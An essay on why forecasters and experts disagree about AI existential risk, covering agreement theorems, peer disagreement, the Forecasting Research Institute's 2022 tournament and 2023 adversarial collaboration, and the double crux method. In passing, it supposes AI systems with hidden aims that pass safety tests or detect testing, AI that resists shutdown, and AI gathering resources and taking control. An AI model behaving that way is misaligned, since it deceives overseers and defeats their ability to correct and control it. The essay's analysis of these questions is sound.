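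*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that, for any finite list of credences stated alternately by two people, some common prior and private information would make the list the start of a perfectly rational conversation, as long as nobody claims certainty and meets with disagreement. In one example, both people say 1/4 twice each and then jump to 3/4. In another, an expert never moves while a pupil's opinion wanders before joining the expert's. So even months of argument without movement can't prove that either person is irrational. Nor can they prove that both are rational, because the prior is chosen to fit the transcript, and someone who wasn't listening would say the same things as an expert with nothing left to learn.

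### How long agreement should take

Two rational people with a common prior can come close to agreeing in a practical amount of time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed this in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), though he had expected the opposite. If the two take turns announcing their credences, they will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much they know. For example, 64 messages are enough for a 75% chance of agreeing to within 25 percentage points, and 1,000 are enough for a 90% chance of agreeing to within 10 points.

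The bound comes from tracking the average squared credence across all the states the prior allows. As long as the two people still have at least a δ chance of differing by more than ε, each message raises this average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, because no credence can, so this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson gets a bound of the same form, with a larger constant, when the messages mean only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of giving exact figures, and *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends such results to people who tell each other only what they would do.

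The bound is less impressive for AI risk because it measures disagreement in percentage points. A skeptic at 0.1% and a worried person at 25% already agree to within 25 points before exchanging any messages. By the formula, getting within one point with 90% probability could take up to 100,000 messages, and they could still end up at 0.1% and 1%. The bound also assumes that people can do the calculations. Aaronson has a procedure for people with limited computing power, but he concedes that it isn't practical yet.

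His comparison with ordinary conversation is more telling. Bob gives a 5% chance that somebody will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice says 90%. Most people in Alice's place would hope to pull Bob up to 10% or 15%. An ideal reasoner in her place should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because her 90% already takes his 5% into account and he knows that. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, note that ideal reasoners can never predict whether the other person's next estimate will be above or below their own latest one. Real people predict this all the time. In an argument about AI risk, for example, they can predict that the skeptic's next estimate will be lower than the one the other person just gave. Cowen and Hanson report that disagreement persists in this way in laboratory experiments too.

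### Which of the conditions fail for AI risk?

A lack of common knowledge is probably not the main problem. Many people in the debate have published their estimates, and although different definitions of doom make the figures hard to compare, nobody doubts that Yudkowsky's is higher than LeCun's. According to Cowen and Hanson, this is nearly enough for the theorem's conclusion to follow. Two people don't have to know each other's exact credences, as long as it is common knowledge between them that one estimate is at least as high as the other. They don't have to be certain of this either, since a small doubt on each side allows only a small difference between their estimates.

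Doubts about the other person's honesty or competence are a bigger obstacle to agreement, because announcing a credence makes it common knowledge only if the listener trusts the speaker. Some skeptics suspect that AI companies warn about their products to advertise how powerful they are, and some of the concerned suspect that people in the industry play down a danger because they profit from it. But such suspicions have to be very strong to justify a hundredfold disagreement. Suppose Ben would adopt Ana's 25% if he were sure that she had reasoned honestly and well, and would stay at 0.1% if he were sure that she hadn't. His credence should be an average of the two, weighted by how likely he thinks each case is. To end up at 1%, he must give her less than a 4% chance of having reasoned honestly and well, which few people would believe of a colleague they respect.

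Aumann gave another reason why people might still disagree. People who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors, and the psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think. Psychologists now call this motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) argues that people who want to reach a conclusion need to find reasons that would satisfy an impartial observer, but what they want influences which memories they search and which rules of inference they use. In one of her experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, who had no reason to feel threatened, consumption made no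 such difference.

If Kunda is right, people can believe what they want only as far as the evidence allows, and there is little decisive evidence about AI catastrophe. A safety researcher whose salary and friendships depend on the danger being real can find respectable arguments for a 25% chance of catastrophe, while an engineer who would feel obliged to quit a well-paid job if the danger were real can find equally respectable arguments for 0.1%. Each will detect wishful thinking more easily in the other, but pointing it out doesn't help anyone decide which of them is right.

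Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber take a more hopeful view in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). They think reasoning evolved for arguing, which would explain why people defend their own views one-sidedly but are much better at judging other people's arguments. They cite experiments with a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About one person in ten solves it alone, but in one study about three-quarters of small discussion groups did. On this theory, skeptics and worried people should learn more from each other than from people who already agree with them. But anyone who solves the card puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, which nobody can do with an estimate of AI risk.

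### The same evidence, different priors

Now suppose that two people are honest, trust each other and reason without bias, but have different priors. One starts at 0.12% and the other at 20%, the median credences of the skeptics and the concerned at the end of the 2023 study. Both then see new evidence and give it a likelihood ratio of 10. The skeptic moves to about 1.2% and the concerned person to about 71%. As with Ana and Ben after the auditors' discovery, both have updated correctly and the gap has widened, this time from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

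| Likelihood ratio of all the new evidence | Skeptic | Worried person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2 |
| 1 (no new evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 208 | 20% | 98% | 78 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

The worried person's odds are about 208 times the skeptic's in every row, and evidence can't change that factor as long as they agree on the likelihood ratios. It therefore takes a likelihood ratio of about 208 to bring the skeptic to 20%, where the worried person started, and by then the worried person is at 98%. But strong enough evidence can push both credences so close to 0% or 100% that they are nearly equal.

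The table also shows why percentage points are a poor measure of whether two people are converging. Reassuring evidence immediately shrinks the gap between their estimates, while alarming evidence widens it until the evidence becomes overwhelming. Someone who tracked only the gap would conclude that good news unites people and bad news polarizes them, even though both people respond to the evidence in exactly the same way.

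In practice, they would also disagree about the likelihood ratios. Suppose an advanced AI system passes every safety test its developers can think of. Ben considers this twice as probable if AI is safe as if it isn't, so he halves his odds of catastrophe. Ana thinks a system with hidden aims would have passed as well, so her odds don't change. If she takes passing every test as a sign that the system can tell when it is being tested, her credence in catastrophe goes up. A prior in Aumann's sense includes these credences about what evidence to expect in each case. When people are uncertain enough about how to interpret what they see, even an endless series of shared observations may not bring them to agreement.

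People in this debate usually draw what they call their priors from other evidence, so pointing to different priors doesn't fully explain why they disagree. A skeptic may start from the long record of failed predictions of doom, and a worried person from what happened to other species when humans arrived. They can share this evidence and discuss which comparison fits AI better. If they still disagree after that, they still have to explain why their deeper priors differ.

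### Cowen and Hanson's charge of dishonesty

Cowen and Hanson doubt that there is a good explanation for why well-informed people disagree. If two people differ because of their upbringing, that is information they ought to be able to allow for. DNA holds far too little information to encode a separate opinion on every subject people argue about, but it might encode a general belief that one reasons better than other people. Someone's opinion on AI risk could then be affected by their mood when they first heard about it, or by how a friend presented it, and their belief that they reason better would keep them from correcting for this. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

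Cowen and Hanson then point out that people object when others favor themselves in this way. Employees complain about a manager who trusts his own judgment over that of better-qualified staff, and parents complain about a school administrator who favors his own son for an award. So people who trust their own reasoning over an opponent's, without evidence that it is better, break a standard they hold others to. Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest because people deceive themselves about why they hold their beliefs, even though they sincerely believe what they say.

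To estimate how many people escape the charge, Cowen and Hanson suppose that one in ten thousand does, and that two billion people each have a hundred long conversations with random others. About a thousand pairs of people who escape it should then have met, recognized each other and stopped disagreeing on any topic where pride in one's own judgment matters. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, except perhaps in cults and among fans, though they admit that this is hard to check. The evidence is weak, because two people who agreed about everything would have little reason to publicize it.

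Aaronson replies by rejecting the common prior. He writes that Sunday school lessons help to set children's priors, rather than updating a prior over all possible religions that the children already share. He suggests that different priors are a large part of what makes people different. His example is Julius Caesar, who dismisses the omens on the Ides of March because a man who thought himself likely to be killed wouldn't be Caesar. This explains disagreement well but does little to justify it. If Ben's 0.1% is part of his character, it provides hardly any evidence about AI, and Ben has as much reason as Ana to notice this. Aaronson himself asks how much confidence people should have in an opinion that they would reverse if they had different genes.

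*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* makes a narrower objection. The usual argument for common priors is that people's credences should differ only because their information differs. At most, this shows that rational people start from the same prior, not that they know what it is or that the other person started from it. Ana and Ben could have the same prior and still each suspect that the other started from a different one.

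Hanson agrees that the answer depends entirely on this assumption. In his blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he writes that people can easily disagree if their priors differ, but can hardly avoid agreeing if they share them. He later described his view in *On Disagreement, Again* as a "mixed intermediate position", which he called unusual for him.

Some people defend disagreement because it is useful. Cowen and Hanson mention that scientists who overrate their own projects may work harder on them, which may speed up science. If everyone in a field held the average opinion about AI risk, the field might neglect ideas that turn out to matter. But researchers can pursue different ideas without reporting different probabilities. A researcher can spend ten years on an unpopular approach because somebody should try it, while agreeing with everyone else that it will probably fail.

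### When an equal disagrees

Philosophers discuss the same problem without assuming that anyone is a perfect reasoner. They call two people peers on a question if they are equally well informed and equally good at thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who remembers that the piano in their childhood home was in the living room. Their sister, who lived there too and is just as honest and as good at remembering such things, says it was in the den. Is it reasonable to remain confident that it was in the living room?

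On conciliatory views, people should become less confident when a peer, someone they consider equally reliable, disagrees with them. In a 2007 paper, the philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. They have done this many times and have been right equally often, but tonight one gets $43 each and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives a general rule. People should ask what chance they would have given themselves, before the disagreement, of being the one who was right if the two of them differed. They should keep to that figure after they disagree, and with a peer it is 50%.

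Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose that the evidence on some question supports a credence of 20%. Ana reads it correctly, while Ben, who is usually just as good, misreads it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both go to 50%. Ana has to move as far as Ben does, and it makes no difference that she was right. Christensen replies that conciliation is only the correct response to a peer's disagreement, and can't repair a mistake that somebody made earlier. Ben's 50% is still unreasonable because of how he got to 80%. Ana's move is reasonable because she can't tell from the inside that she was the one who read the evidence correctly. (A further difficulty is that many able philosophers reject conciliatory views, so a consistent conciliator should have doubts about conciliation. Elga's answer is that any rule for weighing opinions has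 to make an exception for itself.)

According to steadfast views, people who have judged the evidence correctly may keep their conclusion when a peer disagrees. Kelly defended a strong version in 2005, but by 2010 he held a milder one, in which the original evidence and peers' opinions both count, with weights that vary from case to case.

Elga has a powerful objection to steadfastness. If Ana may side with herself each time she and Ben disagree, then after a hundred disagreements she can count the times she thinks she was right and he was wrong. She could conclude that she is the better judge without having checked a single answer. A defender of the steadfast view can reply that it allows people to keep their opinions only if they read the evidence correctly. That answers the objection, but it is frustrating as advice, since both people in a dispute believe they read the evidence correctly.

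### Are superforecasters and AI specialists peers?

Both views are easiest to apply when the two people know they are peers, but AI specialists and superforecasters don't know whether they are. The specialists know more about how AI systems work, the superforecasters have a track record on short-range questions, and neither group has shown that it can predict whether civilizations survive new technologies.

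Elga's rule requires less here than one might expect. He discusses two people who disagree about abortion and about many connected moral and factual questions. Because of those other disagreements, neither would have said in advance that the other was equally likely to be right about abortion, so neither has to change their view. A specialist could likewise argue that a superforecaster who expects slow progress and doubts that AI will ever automate research is not a peer on AI risk, and the superforecaster could say the same of the specialist for the opposite reasons. If they also disagree about whether long theoretical arguments deserve any trust, as people in what philosophers call a deep disagreement do, they will have even less common ground for judging each other.

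Christensen takes a stricter view. He thinks people must judge an opponent's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute, so the specialist can't hold the superforecaster's opinions about AI against them. They can still compare how long each has studied the subject, how accurate each has been before and what each stands to gain. If these comparisons don't clearly favor one side, both should move a long way toward each other. But the middle depends on the scale used. Halfway between 0.12% and 20% is about 10% in percentage points, but about 1.7% on a log-odds scale, where equal likelihood ratios make equal steps. Cowen and Hanson had already warned that people who agree to adopt a middle opinion may disagree about which one.

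Kelly's later view implies that both groups should re-examine the arguments. A specialist who has studied the case for catastrophe and found it strong doesn't have to abandon it just because someone who disagrees has a good record of predicting elections. But the superforecasters' low estimates are still evidence, and they are stronger evidence if many forecasters reached them independently. If most of them relied on the same historical base rate, a hundred forecasters provide little more evidence than one, and the same is true of a hundred specialists who learned the case for catastrophe from each other.

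Cowen and Hanson would have people pool their information about who is the better judge, too. They imagine two witnesses, John and Mary, who disagree about the make of a car that has just sped away. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is nearsighted, both should give more weight to what she saw. If they don't know whose eyes are better, they can start by asking who wears glasses. For AI risk, the equivalent might be a record of predictions that call for both kinds of skill, such as how much AI capabilities will improve in two years or how often deployed systems will cause serious accidents. Such a record would give the specialists and the superforecasters a reason, independent of their existing views on catastrophe, to trust one group more. But someone who expects the danger to come suddenly, from systems unlike any that exist today, can admit that the other side has predicted ordinary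 progress better and still deny that this makes them better judges of catastrophe.

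## What happened when forecasters and experts tried to persuade each other?

In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, brought superforecasters and specialists together to argue about AI risk. FRI recorded their probability estimates and encouraged each side to persuade the other. Both projects lasted months, and neither group moved far toward the other.

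### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity gave probabilities for disasters by 2100 and for dozens of nearer events. Thirty-two of the experts specialized in AI, and the rest in nuclear war, biological risks, climate change or long-run risks in general.

A debater can win by moving the audience away from the truth, so FRI wanted to reward persuasion only when it improved accuracy. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament's four stages gave participants an incentive to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organizers' call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said that teams would write these explanations together. Teams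 could win cash prizes. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander described the hope that experts, who had the knowledge, and superforecasters, who had the skill at prediction, would converge on good estimates.

The experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, according to the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI catastrophes, which include disasters short of extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. These figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), FRI's report on the second study. The experts gave higher estimates than the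 superforecasters for every possible cause of extinction, but the gap was much larger for AI.

The two groups often agreed about the near future. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. (On 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the groups were about equally accurate overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.)

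Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that superforecasters and experts began to exchange arguments only after months of work, when energy was low and nobody had to post on the forum any more. Another could recall many conversations in which both people changed their minds, but none in a comment thread. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

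Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, and done so more freely on questions where nobody would soon catch their mistakes. This would help explain why they failed to converge, which would be puzzling if they had weighed all the evidence as ideal reasoners do. Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years, and also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

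The overestimates suggest that the proponents misjudged how many people shared their worry. The pattern in their own forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2040 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

Critics of the tournament thought the participants hadn't engaged enough. Alexander suspected that many of them had never really encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

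FRI designed its second study partly to test these complaints. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposed views work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Each side has to show it can describe the other's position fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

FRI chose 11 skeptics from the tournament participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. FRI expected all of them to give a probability above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

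The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world's population stayed below a million or its yearly output stayed below $1 trillion.

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Beforehand, the skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and occasionally stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for events by 2030 that would change their estimates. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts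 from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
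| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. The ratio of the concerned group's median odds to the skeptics' fell from about 333 to about 208, which closed only 8% of the gap on a log-odds scale.

Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them (another raised theirs only to correct a typo), which is how the group's mean could fall while its median rose. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. This drop may not have been the result of persuasion, because GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to respond to it.

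Three of the six credited that response. One lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public opinion had made it more likely that countries would coordinate or slow AI research down. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which they had mostly left out of their original estimate. This last update is hard to classify because the prospect of regulation came from outside the project, but the project may have prompted this person to think about it.

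Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason. The third had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which is not clearly a more optimistic forecast. Arguments within the project may have contributed to some of these changes, but judging by the explanations, they played a small part at best.

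### Did the two groups understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The first was that participants had not engaged well with each other's arguments. If that were right, people who came to understand each other's arguments should have moved closer together. To check this understanding, FRI asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side.

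The skeptics made six main points in their own answers. They argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, and that killing everyone is hard. They gave little weight to theory without real examples, and thought there was too little evidence that AI would want to harm people. They expected humans to solve the problems of alignment and control, and thought 2100 was too early for AI that dangerous. When the concerned participants summarized the skeptics' case, they mentioned the difficulty of killing everyone, the number of things that would have to go wrong, the reliance on theory, and people's ability to control dangerous technology.

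The skeptics did about as well at stating the other side's arguments. They mentioned the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, the uselessness of base rates for something unprecedented, and the incentives for AI companies to be careless. They also understood instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and avoiding interference would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The one argument they left out was that survival would require many things to go right. The skeptics themselves thought extinction was the outcome that would require many things to happen.

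Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the first explanation. They allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer than learning to summarize an argument. Carlsmith could have summarized the case for AI risk accurately in 2021, when by his own account he hadn't felt its force. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, while one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

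The themes that Rosenberg and colleagues found in the concerned group's summaries also don't include the skeptics' points about timing or about whether AI would want to harm people. Yet after analyzing the forecasts and the reasons behind them, the researchers thought these two subjects drove the long-term disagreement. This omission makes the test less reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the concerned group overlooked these points, because participants could list only three arguments.

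### Different expectations about the next few years

A second possibility is that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should have agreed about the risk once they imagined the same events. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree only about whether AI will soon be able to improve its own code. If both imagine that it can, they should give similar chances of catastrophe.

FRI asked the participants to do this for dozens of possible events, and most of the disagreement remained. Even the best questions could account for only about 5 to 10% of the disagreement. This doesn't fully rule out the explanation, because FRI never asked people to imagine several of the events happening together. Participants may also have interpreted the same question differently. If a question was about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person might imagine a system that defies governments,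 while a skeptic might imagine one that only technically meets the definition. Their long-term disagreement would then affect their answers to a question about 2030.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the more distant future. One participant suggested a survey on a wider range of outcomes, and its results were more surprising than the main forecasts. In the table below, a "very bad outcome" means that AI causes human extinction, halves the population or brings average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10.

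| Median answers | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Very bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Very bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Very bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No very bad outcome by 3023 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

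The skeptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, and the concerned gave 40%. (The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because they are medians, and the median answer can come from a different person in each row.) Many skeptics didn't think of themselves as unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.

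There are three reasons not to read too much into this agreement. The median skeptic was still more optimistic about the next thousand years than three-quarters of the concerned group. The two groups may also have had different disasters in mind. For the period before 2100, the median skeptic gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in a way that made life much worse, and a 0.02% chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity. The median concerned participant gave 2% and 12%. Finally, most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that resolve within two years, so there is little reason to trust anyone's forecast for the year 3023.

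In the survey, both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100, so their disagreement was about what would happen after that, and how fast. If catastrophe by 2100 requires such AI, the skeptics' initial estimate of 0.10% implies a risk of about 0.11% once it exists, and the concerned group's 25% implies about 28%.

Skeptics gave several reasons why AI that can do 95% of mental work might need another few centuries to become the dominant force. Some expected the remaining 5% to matter a great deal, as it has with self-driving cars, which handle ordinary traffic long before they can handle everything. Others said that power over the physical world requires physical skills, and that robots had progressed more slowly than programs. AI might also run short of useful training data, or not be widely used because it costs too much or societies decide against it. The median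 skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the median concerned participant gave 4%. One skeptic said the risk would look quite different in the 22nd or 23rd century, since it would take time to build such a system, more time for it to become misaligned, and a long time for it to kill everybody.

The groups also disagreed about economic growth. The concerned gave a median 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But members of each group disagreed among themselves about whether such growth would make catastrophe more likely. Across both groups, ten people thought it would, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some thought explosive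 growth would show that AI was dangerously powerful, and others thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI well enough to profit from it. Persuading someone to expect an economic boom may therefore make them less worried.

### Different starting points

The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews, which influenced their opinions on much more than AI. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. By that comparison, people are in danger as soon as AI becomes much more capable than they are.

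This overlaps with the third explanation. Someone who expects slow change will naturally give a date like 2450, so the two groups' timelines may simply be their worldviews applied to AI. The difference in worldviews also helps explain why conversation achieved so little. Participants could spend an hour on whether AI companies would test their systems properly and never discuss whether the Industrial Revolution or the extinction of the mammoth was the better comparison for AI.

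Part of this difference in worldview was that the skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, which the concerned were more willing to rely on. The skeptics said they would respond instead to demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems. A successful theory of how to align AI would lower the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, but would change the skeptics' estimates little.

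Arithmetic gives some support to the skeptics' caution. Suppose that catastrophe requires six steps. A person who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it have happened, arrives at 26%, while a person who gives each step one chance in three arrives at 0.14%. A moderate difference at every step can therefore produce a huge difference at the end. The step probabilities are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' medians. The skeptics' own case has the same weakness, however. If survival instead requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance, the risk of catastrophe is 74%. The groups disagreed about which outcome should count as the default, and distrust of long arguments doesn't resolve that disagreement.

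They also disagreed about whom to trust. Each group said it would learn a lot if people like its own members changed their minds, and the skeptics cared little whether alignment researchers did. One skeptic said these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their opinion wouldn't necessarily be a reason to follow them. Rosenberg and colleagues think people treat their peers' opinions mainly as information, since a surprising change of mind among careful thinkers suggests something new has come to light. But they acknowledge that deference to a social group could produce the same answers.

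### Objections to the 2023 study

FRI deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how stubborn people are in general. The 1% cutoff wasn't extreme for superforecasters, because at least half of those in the tournament were below it. The concerned group was more unusual, since FRI looked for people who would give more than 10%, while the median AI expert in the tournament had given 3% for extinction. Studying why people disagree requires participants who disagree, but the most committed members of each side may also have the most to lose by changing their minds.

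The groups were also small. In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest answer, and one person can shift it noticeably. The participant who went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking AI risk seriously moved exactly as far as the group's median did. FRI kept the study small to get more time and attention from each person. The tournament had nearly eight times as many participants, and their views did not converge either, so the result is unlikely to depend on a few stubborn individuals.

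A third complaint is that nobody will know whether forecasts about 2100 were right in time to reward or embarrass the forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, three of the researchers behind the tournament, warned before it began that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022). In the 2023 study, FRI paid participants by the hour, which rewarded effort but not accuracy. Some participants even worked extra hours without pay. But people can also work hard at defending an opinion, and without feedback, they may do so for 80 hours and feel that they were inquiring with an open mind.

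The format of the questions may also have affected the estimates. When FRI asked members of the public about extinction in terms of odds, such as one in a million, their answers were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. One FRI employee thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had thought about the risks before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that this didn't show how much weaker it was. Any such effect among the participants could change the size of the gap between the groups, but it wouldn't explain why discussion failed to close that gap.

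Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the emphasis on extinction misrepresents what worries people like him. His credences otherwise resembled the concerned group's, but he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. If AI systems took permanent control but left a reasonable number of people alive, FRI's main question would resolve as "no catastrophe". The participant who moved probability from catastrophe to takeover faced this problem.

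FRI also asked about other outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 1%. The ratio between the groups is 32 on this question instead of 250, so part of their original disagreement was about whether anyone would survive. But this question is also about mass death, which Greenblatt's worst cases need not involve. The question about AI displacing humans is closer to his worry, but he found it ambiguous. It isn't clear whether it would cover people who defer to AI advisers that serve them faithfully, or people who gradually turn themselves into machines. Some participants said such a displacement needn't be bad. The study therefore doesn't show how much the two groups disagree about a hostile takeover that people survive.

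### How much could argument have achieved?

Fifteen of the 22 participants changed their estimates for reasons other than correcting a typo, a high rate for people who had already taken a position. This shows that people can update without converging. The skeptics' changes largely cancelled out.

In other fields, too, people who work with their opponents seldom give up their position. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars who had taken part in such projects said when asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit". Some of these scholars had run studies together and learned when each side's intuition held. FRI's participants had no experiment that could show whether AI would cause a catastrophe,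 and most of their shared questions wouldn't resolve until 2030.

The effect of the discussions is also hard to determine, because FRI had no comparison group that followed the same news in April and May 2023 without taking part. The concerned group's worry might have fallen just as much without the project. Or the release of GPT-4 might have made the skeptics more worried, and talking to the concerned group might have counteracted that.

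The participants had already heard most of the arguments. The skeptics had spent months in the 2022 tournament, and many of the concerned participants studied AI risk for a living, so the best-known arguments had probably had most of their effect before the project began. Another eight weeks of discussion tested whether repetition, detail and a patient opponent could persuade them much further. Someone who has never thought about AI risk could respond very differently to the same arguments.

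## How do you find the question a disagreement turns on?

People who fail to change each other's minds can still find out what would change them. Truong and colleagues tried something like this from the outside when they traced seven contradictions between LeCun and Yampolskiy to three underlying questions. But a transcript doesn't show whether either man would give up his conclusion if he turned out to be wrong about one of those questions, so somebody would have to ask him.

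Double crux is a method for finding the question a disagreement turns on. It was developed by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, and CFAR instructor Duncan Sabien described it in *Double Crux* (2016). A claim is a crux for you if changing your mind about it would also change your mind about the main question. A double crux is a claim that is a crux for both people.

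### How double crux works

Suppose Ana believes some claim A and Ben doesn't. They look for another claim, B, that Ana believes and Ben doesn't, where Ana would give up A if she learned that B was false, and Ben would accept A if he learned that B was true. In Sabien's example, A is that schoolchildren should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Ideally B is easier to check than A. If it isn't, Ana and Ben can repeat the search with B in place of A until they reach a claim they can research.

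Sabien thinks ordinary arguments waste effort because each person has to guess what the other's view depends on. People who want to win also have a reason to hide this, for example by burying the consideration that matters to them among eleven others. Since people know their own beliefs best, it is quicker for them to tell each other what their views depend on. Someone about to hear a ten-minute proof of a side issue can say at the start that it wouldn't change their mind.

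Double crux has four prerequisites. Both people must be able to think that they might be the one who is wrong. They must assume that the other person came to their belief honestly. They must also believe that the question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it in practice, which makes the method a poor fit for some disputes about values. And they must be curious about the answer, or at least about how the other person thinks.

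It helps if both people have agreed to use the method. An angry person who hears "let's talk about the underlying reasons for our beliefs" may suspect a trap. In that case, Sabien recommends explaining one's own reasons first, along with what would refute them, and approaching the other person with the question "What do you see that I don't?"

### Ana and Ben look for a double crux

CFAR teaches the method in five steps. Ana and Ben first choose a disagreement, which can be a difference in confidence, such as her 25% and his 0.1%. They then define their terms, agreeing to talk about extinction by 2100, and narrow the disagreement to a specific case. If a company built an AI system that could do all of its researchers' work, would the company have at least a one-in-ten chance of losing control of it? Ana says yes and Ben says no.

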